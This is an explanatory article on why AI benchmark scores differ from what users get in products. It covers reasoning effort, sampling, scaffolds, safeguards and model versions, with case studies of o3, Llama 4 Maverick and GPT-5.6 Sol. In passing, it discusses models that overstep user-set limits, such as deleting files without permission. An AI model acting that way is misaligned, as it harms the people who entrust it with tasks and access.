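# Evaluation settings and production settings of AI models: reasoning effort, tools and scaffolds

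## What can differ between an evaluation and a product?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and AI developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model. Whoever runs the benchmark chooses which version of the model to run, how long it may reason, what software surrounds it and how many attempts count. The *evaluation setting* is the full configuration behind a reported score. The *production setting* is the configuration a user gets in an app, in a coding agent or through an API (the interface programmers use to send requests to a model), including the defaults that most users never change.

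The software around a model can greatly change its score. The ARC Prize Foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day for ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's own software and 99.9% with OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore ambiguous unless the software is specified.

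In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write a benchmark score as B(M, H), a function of the model M and the harness H, the software around the model. They say people read the score as a measure of the model, of the field's progress on the benchmark, or of the whole working system, and argue that only the last reading is well defined. Their position paper limits this argument to long tasks and models of similar ability. Scores on short question-and-answer tests seem to depend less on the harness. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, tried different prompts and sampling settings with an open model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that is not statistically significant with so few questions.

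### The settings

A model version is a particular set of *weights*, the numbers that training sets. Developers sell several sets of weights under related names and replace them quickly. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), and a score for GPT-6 Astra does not apply to either. A programmer names the model in each request, but a chat app may use a *router*, a component that decides which model answers a message or how much reasoning the message gets.

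Current models usually write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The *reasoning effort* setting controls how much they write, and therefore how much *test-time compute* (computation used to answer rather than to train) goes into a reply. OpenAI's guide for API users lists the levels "none", "low", "medium", "high" and "max", among others. Not every model supports all of them, and several default to medium. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open model, found that raising the effort increased accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 25.3% to 65.6%. Scores hardly changed on benchmarks where the model was already near the top.

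Sampling settings control how the software turns a model's output into text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A higher *temperature* makes unlikely tokens more probable, while *top_p* and *top_k* exclude the least likely ones. Because the draw is random, a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, so an evaluator has to decide how many attempts to allow. *pass@1* is the share of tasks a model solves in one attempt, and *pass@k* is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model solves 88.0% of a set of reverse-engineering tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. A user who cannot tell which of four answers is right gets a success rate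 closer to the lower figure.

*Tools* are functions that a model can call, such as web search or code execution. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. A model with a search tool can look up answers instead of recalling them, which changes what a knowledge test measures, so benchmark tables often carry labels such as "with tools" or "no tools".

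The *scaffold*, also called a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, prompts and memory and runs it in a loop. On each pass, the scaffold assembles an input from the task, the instructions, the list of tools and the record of earlier steps. It then reads the model's output, executes any tool call, handles errors and either continues or stops. In Zhang and colleagues' formal description, s_t is everything that has accumulated by step t, and the model chooses its next action using only c(s_t), the part of s_t that the scaffold selects. A poor selection can make a capable model fail. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), an experiment with a benchmark of general assistant tasks, one Claude Opus model scored 56% with its worst scaffold and 84% with its best on the same tasks.

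Changing the scaffold can also change how models rank against each other. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely different scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models. Agreement ranges from 0.151 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.852 on one about reproducing scientific results. The low figure is very uncertain (its interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577), but even agreement of 0.577 would allow considerable differences in ranking.

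*Context handling* matters once a task grows longer than the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The software can then drop the oldest messages (*truncation*) or replace them with a summary (*compaction*). Software also differs in whether it keeps the model's reasoning from earlier steps in its input or discards it after each step. If the reasoning is discarded, the model has to work out its situation again every time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes these mechanisms to support the company's view that evaluations also measure API settings, scaffold design and prompting.

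A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the developer or operator places before the user's message, about things such as tone, format and when to use a tool. Evaluators often use a very short system prompt or none. Epoch AI compared four public code libraries that run GPQA Diamond and found that one sent "You are a helpful assistant", two sent no system prompt and one varied the text by model. A consumer app's system prompt may be much longer.

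Finally, an evaluation and a product can differ in their *production safeguards*, which are classifiers, monitors and confirmation steps that run around a deployed model and can block an answer, pause a task or ask the user to approve an action. OpenAI switched them off to test whether GPT-6 Astra could turn known software flaws into working attacks, and reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench, one benchmark of this ability. The version that customers received at launch refuses to write even a proof-of-concept exploit.

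### Different weights, or the same weights run differently

These differences fall into two groups. Sometimes the product and the evaluated model have different weights, even though they share a name. In other cases, the weights are the same but the settings differ.

If a product and an evaluation use different settings, a user can often reduce the difference, at least through an API, by raising the reasoning effort or adding a tool. Users can't correct a difference in weights this way, because settings don't change the weights. Different weights are also harder to detect, since an outsider sees only the model's name and its answers. In a footnote to its GPT-6 Astra results, OpenAI explains that its scores for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, are for the version in the API and two OpenAI products, and that the version in the ordinary ChatGPT chat is "slightly different". OpenAI does not say in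 the footnote whether the weights differ or only the settings.

Names can also mislead when two of them refer to the same model run in different ways. This may be true of Anthropic's Claude Fable and a model called Mythos, which OpenAI describes as Fable with fewer safeguards. On two benchmarks in the same announcement, the scores OpenAI lists for Fable come from Mythos.

Open-weight models, which anyone may download and host, can perform differently from one host to another even when the weights are identical. Epoch AI sent the same questions to several companies that host the same models and got different scores. Some hosts cut answers off below the length they advertised. In one case, the effort setting was lost on its way through an intermediary to Amazon's service, so low, medium and high effort all performed alike. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory,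 is a borderline case between the two groups because it changes the weights' values. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, treats quantisation as part of how a provider serves a model. That classification seems more useful because the host makes the choice after the developer has released the weights.

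### Three kinds of claim

Whether a gap matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. A *product claim* is about what a system can do for a buyer. A *harm claim* is about what a model could help someone do, such as break into a network. A *behaviour claim* is about how safely the model acts, for instance whether it stays within the limits a user has set. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra includes a score for each: 59.3% on a test of multi-step professional work, the 100% on ExploitBench, and 2.4% on an internal test of safety in computer use, where lower is better.

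An evaluation can show more ability or better conduct than the model would show in production. If it overstates useful ability, the buyer pays for performance they don't get, though a trial on their own work will usually reveal this. If it overstates harmful ability, the developer restricts access or adds safeguards beyond what the risk required, which burdens legitimate users but is otherwise the less harmful mistake. Overstating good conduct is worse, because people hand over tasks and passwords to a system that oversteps more often than they believe, and they may find out only after the damage is done.

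If an evaluation understates what a model can do, the buyer passes over a useful product and a cautious user supervises the model more than necessary. A developer who underestimates the model's ability to cause harm may release it with too little protection.

The right evaluation setting therefore depends on the claim, and a difference from the product's defaults is not always a fault. An attacker, for example, will set the effort higher than medium. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools, scaffolds and compute. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators of capability to use the strongest credible setup, and calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure. A run at maximum effort with the safeguards off is a reasonable basis for a harm claim, though a separate test has to establish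 whether the safeguards hold. The same run is of little use to a buyer, who needs *external validity*, meaning that results under test conditions carry over to real use. The International Network recommends external validity as a design principle alongside comparability between models, which may require identical prompts and settings that no product uses.

Claims about a model's behaviour have the least guidance. The International Network's document does not cover tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and OpenAI does not try to settle how outside evaluators should run them. The natural configuration to test is the one people will deploy, and the evidence so far suggests that averages can hide the cases that matter. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the choice of scaffold by itself explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark.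 But one simple scaffold, which splits a task into pieces and merges the answers, produced one additional failure for every 14 cases.

### An invented example

Suppose a company launches a model called Heron 3 and announces that it solves 82% of the tasks in a software repair benchmark. The company, the model and every entry below are invented.

| Setting | Behind the launch score | Default in the app | Could a reader discover the difference? |
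|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Weights saved on 2 March | Weights saved on 20 April, after further training for shorter answers | No, unless the company discloses it |
| Reasoning effort | Max | Medium, which a router lowers for messages that look easy | In part: a footnote gives "max", but the company does not document the router |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0; a task counts as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds | One answer, at an unknown temperature | In part: the footnote mentions eight attempts |
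| Tools | Code execution | Code execution and web search | Yes, from the footnote and the app's menu |
| Scaffold | In-house loop of up to 500 steps | The app's own loop, which stops after 40 | In part: users notice the stop, but the company has published neither loop |
| Context handling | Compaction, with earlier reasoning retained | Truncation, with earlier reasoning discarded | Only by experiment, and not reliably |
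| System prompt | Two sentences about the repository | Several pages on tone, format and refusals | No, unless the company publishes both texts |
| Production safeguards | Off | A classifier on every message; confirmation before deleting a file | In part: users meet the confirmations, but the launch page omits that the test ran without them |

A reader who relies only on the published material can address only the difference in tools. A programmer with API access could remove several of the others by requesting maximum effort, writing a longer loop and running eight attempts, if they have tests to identify the attempt that worked. The differences due to the April weights and, very likely, the classifier would remain.

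A buyer who expects the app to reach 82% will probably be disappointed, since most of the differences favour the launch run. Web search is the exception and might help the app. Someone who wants to know whether Heron 3 could assist an attacker should start from the launch column and may well want an even stronger configuration. If the company had also measured, with the confirmation step off, how often Heron 3 deletes files without permission, the result could make the app look more dangerous than it is.

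The effects of the differences in the table do not simply add, which is why Zhang and colleagues include an interaction term in their analysis. For example, a scaffold that makes a model check its own work helps an overconfident model more than a careful one. In the coding tests of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, more effort always produced longer output with every scaffold, but the share of tasks solved rose unevenly and in most cases dipped or levelled off at some point. A reader who knew every entry in the table could therefore guess the direction of the gap between evaluation and product, but not its size. Measuring the size would require running the benchmark again with the app's settings.

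## How did the o3 shown in 2024 differ from the o3 users got?

OpenAI demonstrated its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. The released model scored much lower than the demonstrated one on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles run by the ARC Prize Foundation, and on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. These scores are now out of date, since OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra gives 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that Epoch AI had declared FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated. The case is still useful because ARC Prize itself tested both versions of o3 and published a list of what had changed.

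### What ARC-AGI-1 tests

An ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A rule might be to remove the highest and lowest objects. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, and the answer counts only if every cell is right. François Chollet, who created the benchmark in 2019, meant it to require only nearly innate concepts, such as objects, numbers and basic geometry. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, note that nearly all evaluations give models the grids as text, with a digit for each colour.

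Chollet published 800 of the original 1,000 tasks, half as a training set and half as an evaluation set. The main o3 scores come from a semi-private set of 100 other tasks. The public can't see these tasks, but they pass through a developer's servers during a test. ARC Prize also has a fully private set for its contest. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* explains that ARC Prize could not use that set for o3 because o3 needed OpenAI's API and could not run on the contest's own servers.

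Earlier OpenAI models had done poorly. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* quotes a list from ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop in which GPT-4o scored 5% and o1 scored 32% at high effort.

### The scores before and after release

ARC Prize now calls the December model o3-preview. It tested that model in two configurations at OpenAI's direction, and in April it tested the released o3 at all three effort levels.

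| Version and setting | Samples per task | Tasks answered | Score on the semi-private set |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, low compute | 6 | Not stated | 75.7% |
| o3-preview, high compute | 1,024 | Not stated | 87.5% |
| o3, low effort | Not stated | Not stated | 41% |
| o3, medium effort | Not stated | 93 of 100 | 53% |
| o3, high effort | Not stated | 37 of 100 | No valid score |

The 75.7% result met the $10,000 compute limit of ARC Prize's public leaderboard. The 87.5% result took about 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the low-compute run used 33.5 million tokens and the high-compute run 5.7 billion. Dividing by the number of tasks and samples per task gives about 56,000 tokens per sample for both runs. The high-compute configuration therefore made about 171 times as many attempts, rather than reasoning for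 longer in each one. The post does not explain how the system chose an answer from these attempts, though majority voting, which picks the most frequent answer, is a common method.

The word "low" therefore means different things in the two rounds of tests. For o3-preview it referred to the number of samples, while for the released o3 it refers to how much the model reasons. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* compares the preview's 76% at low compute with the released model's 41% at low effort, which makes the two settings look more alike than they are. A fairer comparison would keep the number and length of attempts the same, but ARC Prize published no such run. According to Beger and colleagues, ARC Prize usually counts a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeds.

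Even so, the gap is too large for scoring to explain. At medium effort, o3 returned no answer on seven tasks, which ARC Prize counted as wrong. If all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%, still almost 16 points below the preview's lower score. Scores on 100 tasks have a standard error of four or five points, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap either. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), ARC Prize's paper on a harder successor to the benchmark, puts the released o3 slightly behind ARChitects, an entry in the foundation's 2024 contest that scored 56.0%. The preview had beaten that entry by almost 20 points.

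At high effort, the released o3 often timed out or failed to respond, and it returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks. It got 82% of those 37 right, which looks close to the preview's result, but they were probably easier than the other 63. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) explains that they were not a random sample. Earlier answers were right more often than later ones, and the tasks o3 never answered tended to be ones that models using less compute also failed.

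The 82% is about 30 correct answers out of 37, so the score on all 100 tasks depends on how the missing results are counted. Counting them as wrong, as ARC Prize did at medium effort, would give about 30%, and counting them all as right would give about 93%. The 82% is also not evidence that high effort helped, because medium effort may have done equally well on the same easy tasks. When both levels solved a task, high effort generally used more tokens. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard and advised against reporting it as a score.

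### What had changed

ARC Prize lists five differences between the two versions, based largely on what OpenAI told it. It does not estimate how much each contributed to the gap.

OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 is a different model from the one shown in December 2024, and The Decoder reports that it is also smaller and has a different architecture. Because the weights differed, no setting could have restored the December version. A smaller model could well be worse at unfamiliar puzzles, and this alone might explain much of the gap. Nobody outside OpenAI can check, because the company never released the preview.

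The released model also accepts images, whereas the preview handled only text. This difference probably matters least, since ARC Prize's standard test presents the puzzles as text. Image input would have made a large difference if the test had used it. On ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the same format, Beger and colleagues found that the released o3 at medium effort solved 77.1% of tasks from text and 5.6% from images. Training a model to read images might have weakened its ability with text, but none of the published tests show this.

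OpenAI also indicated that the production model does not offer the level of compute that the preview used. More compute raised both models' scores. Going from 6 to 1,024 samples added 11.8 points for the preview, and going from low to medium effort added 12 points for the released model. But the released model at medium effort still scored 22.7 points below the preview with only six samples. Compute could explain that whole gap only if the preview did much worse with fewer than six samples, or if it used much more reasoning per attempt than the released model. ARC Prize's posts don't contain the figures needed to rule out either possibility.

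The fourth difference is training data, which ARC Prize's two posts describe differently. The December post says OpenAI trained o3-preview on 75% of the *public training set*, or about 300 of its 400 tasks. The April post says 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which, taken literally, would have to include some of the tasks ARC Prize uses for evaluation. The December wording is more specific and more plausible, and it means the preview was trained on similar puzzles, but not necessarily on the ones in the test.

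Training of this kind can raise scores a great deal. The best program in the 2024 contest reached about 54% on the private tasks. Beger and colleagues describe it as a language model fine-tuned with many additional examples and trained further during the test. GPT-4o scored 5% without such preparation, although on a different set of tasks. OpenAI says it did not train the released o3 directly on ARC-AGI tasks, but ARC Prize thinks some indirect exposure is likely because many of the tasks are public. In December, ARC Prize said it had not yet tested a version of the preview without the ARC training, so the size of that training's effect on the score is unknown.

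Finally, OpenAI tuned the released model for chat and other products. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said that the company had optimised it for real-world use, speed and cost, which might lead to benchmark "disparities", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Tuning for chat could in principle lower a score if the model then gave correct grids in a format that the scoring software rejects. When Beger and colleagues accepted other formats on ConceptARC, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 60.2% to 72.5% but o3's stayed at 77.1%, so formatting is unlikely to be the problem for o3. Tuning the model to answer faster seems a more likely cause of a lower score, but its effect would overlap with that of reduced compute.

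In October 2025, Beger and colleagues wrote that the reasons for the discrepancy "are not known". The evidence fits a combination of a weaker model, less compute and no ARC training, but does not show how much each contributed. OpenAI could narrow this down by running the preview without its ARC training, or with only one or two samples per task.

### What the preview cost to run

OpenAI had not set a price for o3 in December 2024, so ARC Prize had to estimate the cost. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, written at the time, gives ARC Prize's first estimate for the low-compute configuration as $6,677 for the 400 public evaluation tasks, or about $17 a task. ARC Prize gave no cost for the high-compute configuration, only that it used 172 times as much compute. *Merry Christmas from OpenAI*, a blog post from the time, estimated the high-compute cost at about $3,500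 a task on the semi-private set, compared with $20 for low compute.

In March 2025, ARC Prize recalculated the costs using the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model. The estimate for high compute rose to perhaps $30,000 a task, BusinessGhana reported. Knoop said o1-pro was a closer match because of how much compute it used, but called it "still a proxy". In December 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of $80 per million tokens for o3-pro, a later and more powerful variant of o3. The estimates fell to $26 a task for low compute and $4,560 for high compute, or $456,000 for all 100 semi-private tasks.

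One entry in ARC Prize's cost table doesn't fit the latest price of $80 per million tokens. The table gives $66,772 for the low-compute run on the public tasks, but the 111 million tokens in that run would cost $8,880 at that price. The listed figure is about ten times the original estimate, so it is probably left over from March.

The estimates changed because the assumed price changed, while the number of tokens stayed the same. The assumed price also affects whether the 75.7% result met the leaderboard's cost limit. The leftover figure implies a price of about $600 per million tokens in March, and at that price the low-compute run on the semi-private set would have cost about $20,000, twice the limit. The estimates don't show what OpenAI spent, but they suggest why a company might not offer the high-compute configuration to ordinary users, especially as ARC Prize had paid people about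 $5 a task to solve the same kind of puzzle.

### The second gap, on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of math problems by more than 60 mathematicians. OpenAI reported in December 2024 that o3 had solved 25.2% of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said the result came from "aggressive test-time compute settings" and that all other models were below 2%. Epoch AI published its own result of about 10% for the released o3 on 18 April 2025, according to *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025).

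Epoch AI offered three possible explanations for the difference in scores: OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold, more test-time compute, or a different selection of problems. OpenAI's score may have been for the 180 problems in the November 2024 version of the benchmark, while Epoch AI used 290 problems from the February 2025 version.

The choice of problems is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 solved, and if the newer set contains all of the older one, a model that solved those 45 and none of the additional 110 would still score almost 16%. An earlier discrepancy suggests that the scaffold and the compute could have had a larger effect. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that OpenAI reported that o3-mini, a smaller model, solved over 32% of FrontierMath at high effort with a Python tool, while Epoch AI got 11%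 with its own scaffold. OpenAI's figure was for first attempts, so extra attempts at each problem do not explain that gap. There is no sign that the two organisations tested different versions of o3-mini.

OpenAI had also commissioned FrontierMath, which Epoch AI needed its permission to disclose. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that the partnership announcement did not explain OpenAI's data access and ownership rights. OpenAI's involvement is a reason to give more weight to independent runs, but it is not evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems.

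BusinessGhana reported that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score for o3, which matched Epoch AI's later figure. If that score came from a run with less compute, as seems likely, the released o3 did about as well on FrontierMath as the preview had under more ordinary conditions. But on ARC-AGI-1, even the preview's low-compute configuration scored well above the released o3. The preview's training on ARC puzzles might explain the difference between the two benchmarks, though taking six samples per task may also have helped.

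## Which other models were shown in one version and released in another?

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, in early April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released o3. The announcement included a high leaderboard score from a different version of Maverick, which Meta did not release. Outsiders could compare the two versions directly, because anyone could download the released weights and enter them on the same leaderboard.

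### Llama 4 Maverick

The leaderboard was Chatbot Arena, whose operator was then called LMArena and is now Arena. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used in sports rankings. Only the differences between models' scores matter. A model 50 points ahead of another should win about 57% of their contests, and one 100 points ahead should win about 64%.

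In its announcement, Meta credited "an experimental chat version" of Maverick with 1417 points, which put it second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta thus disclosed that the version was different, but the wording was easy to miss. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison first reported that Maverick itself was in second place, then added a correction. Meta also claimed a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" for Maverick in the same sentence as the score, so it used an unreleased model's score to support a claim about the released model's value.

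Many users found that Maverick behaved very differently on Chatbot Arena than on other services, even with Meta's recommended system prompt, according to Interconnects' *Llama 4*. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that the Arena version was labelled as optimised for conversation.

Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers in this data were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model. Arena also promised to update its policies, and it added the downloadable version to its leaderboard, where it was in 32nd place by 12 April.

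The fall from 2nd to 32nd may have been less serious than it sounds, since many models on the leaderboard were only a few points apart. Other tests put the released model in the upper part of the field, though they don't support second place. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks it 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, a company with a similar index, gave it 49 points, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind DeepSeek's V3, which scored 53.

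Length and formatting probably explain only part of the difference. When Arena's scores are adjusted for both, an option it calls style control, the experimental version falls from second to fifth. If style had been its only advantage, it should have fallen much further. The comparison is rough, because the adjustment also changes every other model's score.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven quality users saw on hosting services that needed a few days to set the model up properly. He also denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained it on test questions. Hosting problems may well explain some of the early complaints, but they can't explain why the leaderboard had a different model. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that Meta also denied boosting its scores with results from an internal version. That denial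 is hard to reconcile with the announcement's reference to an experimental version, although Meta could fairly point out that it had mentioned that version.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". The team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", he said, according to Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*. This suggests the practice went beyond Chatbot Arena, but LeCun's remarks are weak evidence on the details. He had said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, and he was leaving to start a company with a rival approach. In the quoted remarks, he doesn't name any other benchmark or accuse anyone of training on test questions.

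### Picking the best of many versions

Meta appears to have tried many versions on Chatbot Arena before the launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) attributes 27 unreleased models on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025 to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. It also reports another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for questions about images.

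To find these models, the researchers ran a script that collected 5,864 contests and asked the anonymous models who they were. The counts are estimates, because some attributions rest on a single answer and the answers can be wrong. Several of Arena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT, and the researchers had to reassign them. Fourteen models never named a developer, so the true totals could be higher. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this in the paper.

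Testing many versions and publishing only the best score creates *selection bias*. Suppose a model's true score is 1300, and each test is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. A single test gives 1300 on average. If the developer enters two identical copies and publishes the better result, there is a three in four chance that at least one copy scores high, so the published score averages 1305. With four copies, the average is 1308.75.

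Real differences between versions can also raise the best score. Suppose a test has no error, and two versions score 1290 and 1310. Publishing 1310 is accurate if the developer releases that version. If it releases the other one under the same name, users get a model that scores 20 points lower than the published score, and more testing of the better version won't reveal the problem.

Singh and colleagues combine luck and real differences in one formula. When a developer picks the best of N versions, the expected gain is roughly

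√(σ_true² + σ_noise²) × √(2 ln N)

where σ_true is the spread in the versions' real scores and σ_noise is the random error in a measured score. The random error is about 347/√n points after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. For 50 identical versions, σ_true is zero and the formula gives a gain of 17.7 points. If the real scores have a spread of 20 points, the gain rises to about 59. (The paper gives 56, which is the result without the random error.)

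In the paper's main simulation, testing 20 versions produced a gain of about 50 points. The paper's summary box gives about 100 points for ten versions, which would require more than twice the spread. The larger figure is probably left over from an earlier draft, since Arena criticised a claim of "100+ points" when it replied to the paper.

Arena objected that the simulated gain depends on a spread the researchers chose. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which disappears as new votes come in. A model with an 11-point lead would win about 52% of contests.

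Arena's 11 points and the paper's 17.7 are closer than they look. The paper's figure uses √(2 ln N), an approximation that is too high for small N. With 50 versions it equals 2.8, while the exact value for normally distributed errors is about 2.25, which reduces 17.7 to roughly 14. By either side's figure, luck alone adds little once a model has a few thousand votes. Neither figure measures how much the versions really differed. Singh and colleagues could not measure this for Meta or anyone else because they had no access to the private models' scores.

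They ran a small experiment with Cohere's own models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the error ranges overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but such noise can move a new model by several places. In a second test, two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. If the published error ranges are 95% intervals, that difference is a little over twice its standard error, so at least part of it is probably real. One pair of models is weak evidence, but it makes a spread of tens of points plausible.

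Developers can also train a model to suit voters' tastes. When Singh and colleagues replaced 70% of a model's fine-tuning data with data from Chatbot Arena, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena noted that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as the judge, so the size of the gain may not carry over to human voters. The result still shows how a version made for one leaderboard could do well there without being better in general, which fits what happened with Maverick.

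Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish the score of every version tested and to limit how many a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. Arena instead said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes after release. New votes correct for luck, but they would not have helped with Maverick, because they would have been for the experimental version rather than the released one. Checking that the listed model is the released one would be a more direct remedy. Arena also said it had always published results only for publicly available models, but the experimental Maverick had been in second place on its leaderboard.

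### When is it reasonable to show an unreleased model?

Developers that want to publish scores on launch day have to do some testing before release. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the AI company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that the model checkpoint (a saved set of weights), its configuration and the harness are typically still changing in the final days. Arena argues that early feedback from private tests helps developers find their best model, and Singh and colleagues accept that there are valid reasons for testing anonymous models in development. Showing a model early can also tell the public what may be coming, as OpenAI did with o3-preview four months before o3 went on sale.

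The objections to this practice are mainly about incentives and checking. Willison argued that if developers can test dozens of versions and keep the poor scores private, the leaderboard rewards them for gaming it. Keeping those scores private also hides useful information about how well they are doing at building models. Interconnects objected to Meta withholding the model behind its main result. This objection is especially strong for an open-weight release, because part of the appeal of such a release is that outsiders can check the developer's claims.

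How much this matters depends on whether the company is announcing a research result or making a claim about a product. The clearest example of a research result is in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, which reported progress on a problem about prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best proven result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and OpenAI says that Astra helped reduce it to 186.

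OpenAI published the proof, and mathematicians can check it without access to the model. If the proof is correct, the theorem is true regardless of which weights produced the proof, whether the company ever released them, how many attempts failed or how much people helped. A developer can therefore present such a proof as a research result without implying that customers can get the same help.

A customer needs to know how often the released model solves problems like theirs. One proof isn't enough to show this, because it doesn't include the number of failed attempts, and "helped" doesn't specify how much of the work people did. To support a claim about the product, the developer would have to test the released model on a set of problems, using settings available to customers, and report the share it solved.

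Benchmark scores are closer to product claims, because buyers use them to compare models and usually can't verify them without the model that was tested. A score from an unreleased version is still informative if the developer names the version separately and reports the released version's score beside it. Meta named the unreleased version separately, in a phrase that many people overlooked, but left Arena to report the released version's score.

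### The other GPT-5.6 Sol

A milder version of the problem appears in the scores for the older GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI first gave Sol 5.5% on a test of writing exploits for recent browser flaws, then changed the figure to 11.5%. It told Forlini that it was considering changing it back because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

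The page now gives 5.5%, with a different explanation in a footnote. OpenAI attributes the low score to the benchmark's limit of 300 turns, which customers using maximum effort would not face, and adds that Sol reached 11.5% "at similar settings" when it hit fewer limits. The explanation given to Forlini suggests that 11.5% overstates the product's performance, while the footnote suggests that 5.5% understates it. Both explanations could be true, but it is unclear what the Sol on sale would score.

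It is even less clear how Sol performed in ChatGPT Chat, the ordinary chat product. OpenAI describes the version there only as "slightly different" from the one it evaluated. OpenAI already warns in a general note on the same page that production ChatGPT may give different output because of its system prompts and tools. But it treats its coding agent Codex and ChatGPT Work as having the evaluated version, even though they presumably have their own prompts and tools too. The difference in ChatGPT Chat therefore probably goes beyond prompts and tools, such as different weights or a different level of reasoning.

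"Slightly" may be accurate, but OpenAI gives no score for the Chat version that would let readers check. This makes the comparison with Astra less useful to people who used Sol in ChatGPT Chat. On OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, for example, the error rate falls from 12.2% for Sol to 4.2% for Astra. Chat users may see a larger or smaller improvement, because the error rate of their version of Sol could have been above or below 12.2%.

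## How much does reasoning effort change scores, and what do people run?

A user can run the same weights a developer evaluated and still get worse results if the developer used a higher reasoning effort. How much this matters depends on how far the extra effort raises the score and how many people leave the setting at its default.

### How an effort setting works

A programmer can set the effort level in each API request. Anthropic's current models accept five levels (low, medium, high, xhigh and max), a range close to OpenAI's. If the request doesn't name a level, the API uses the model's default.

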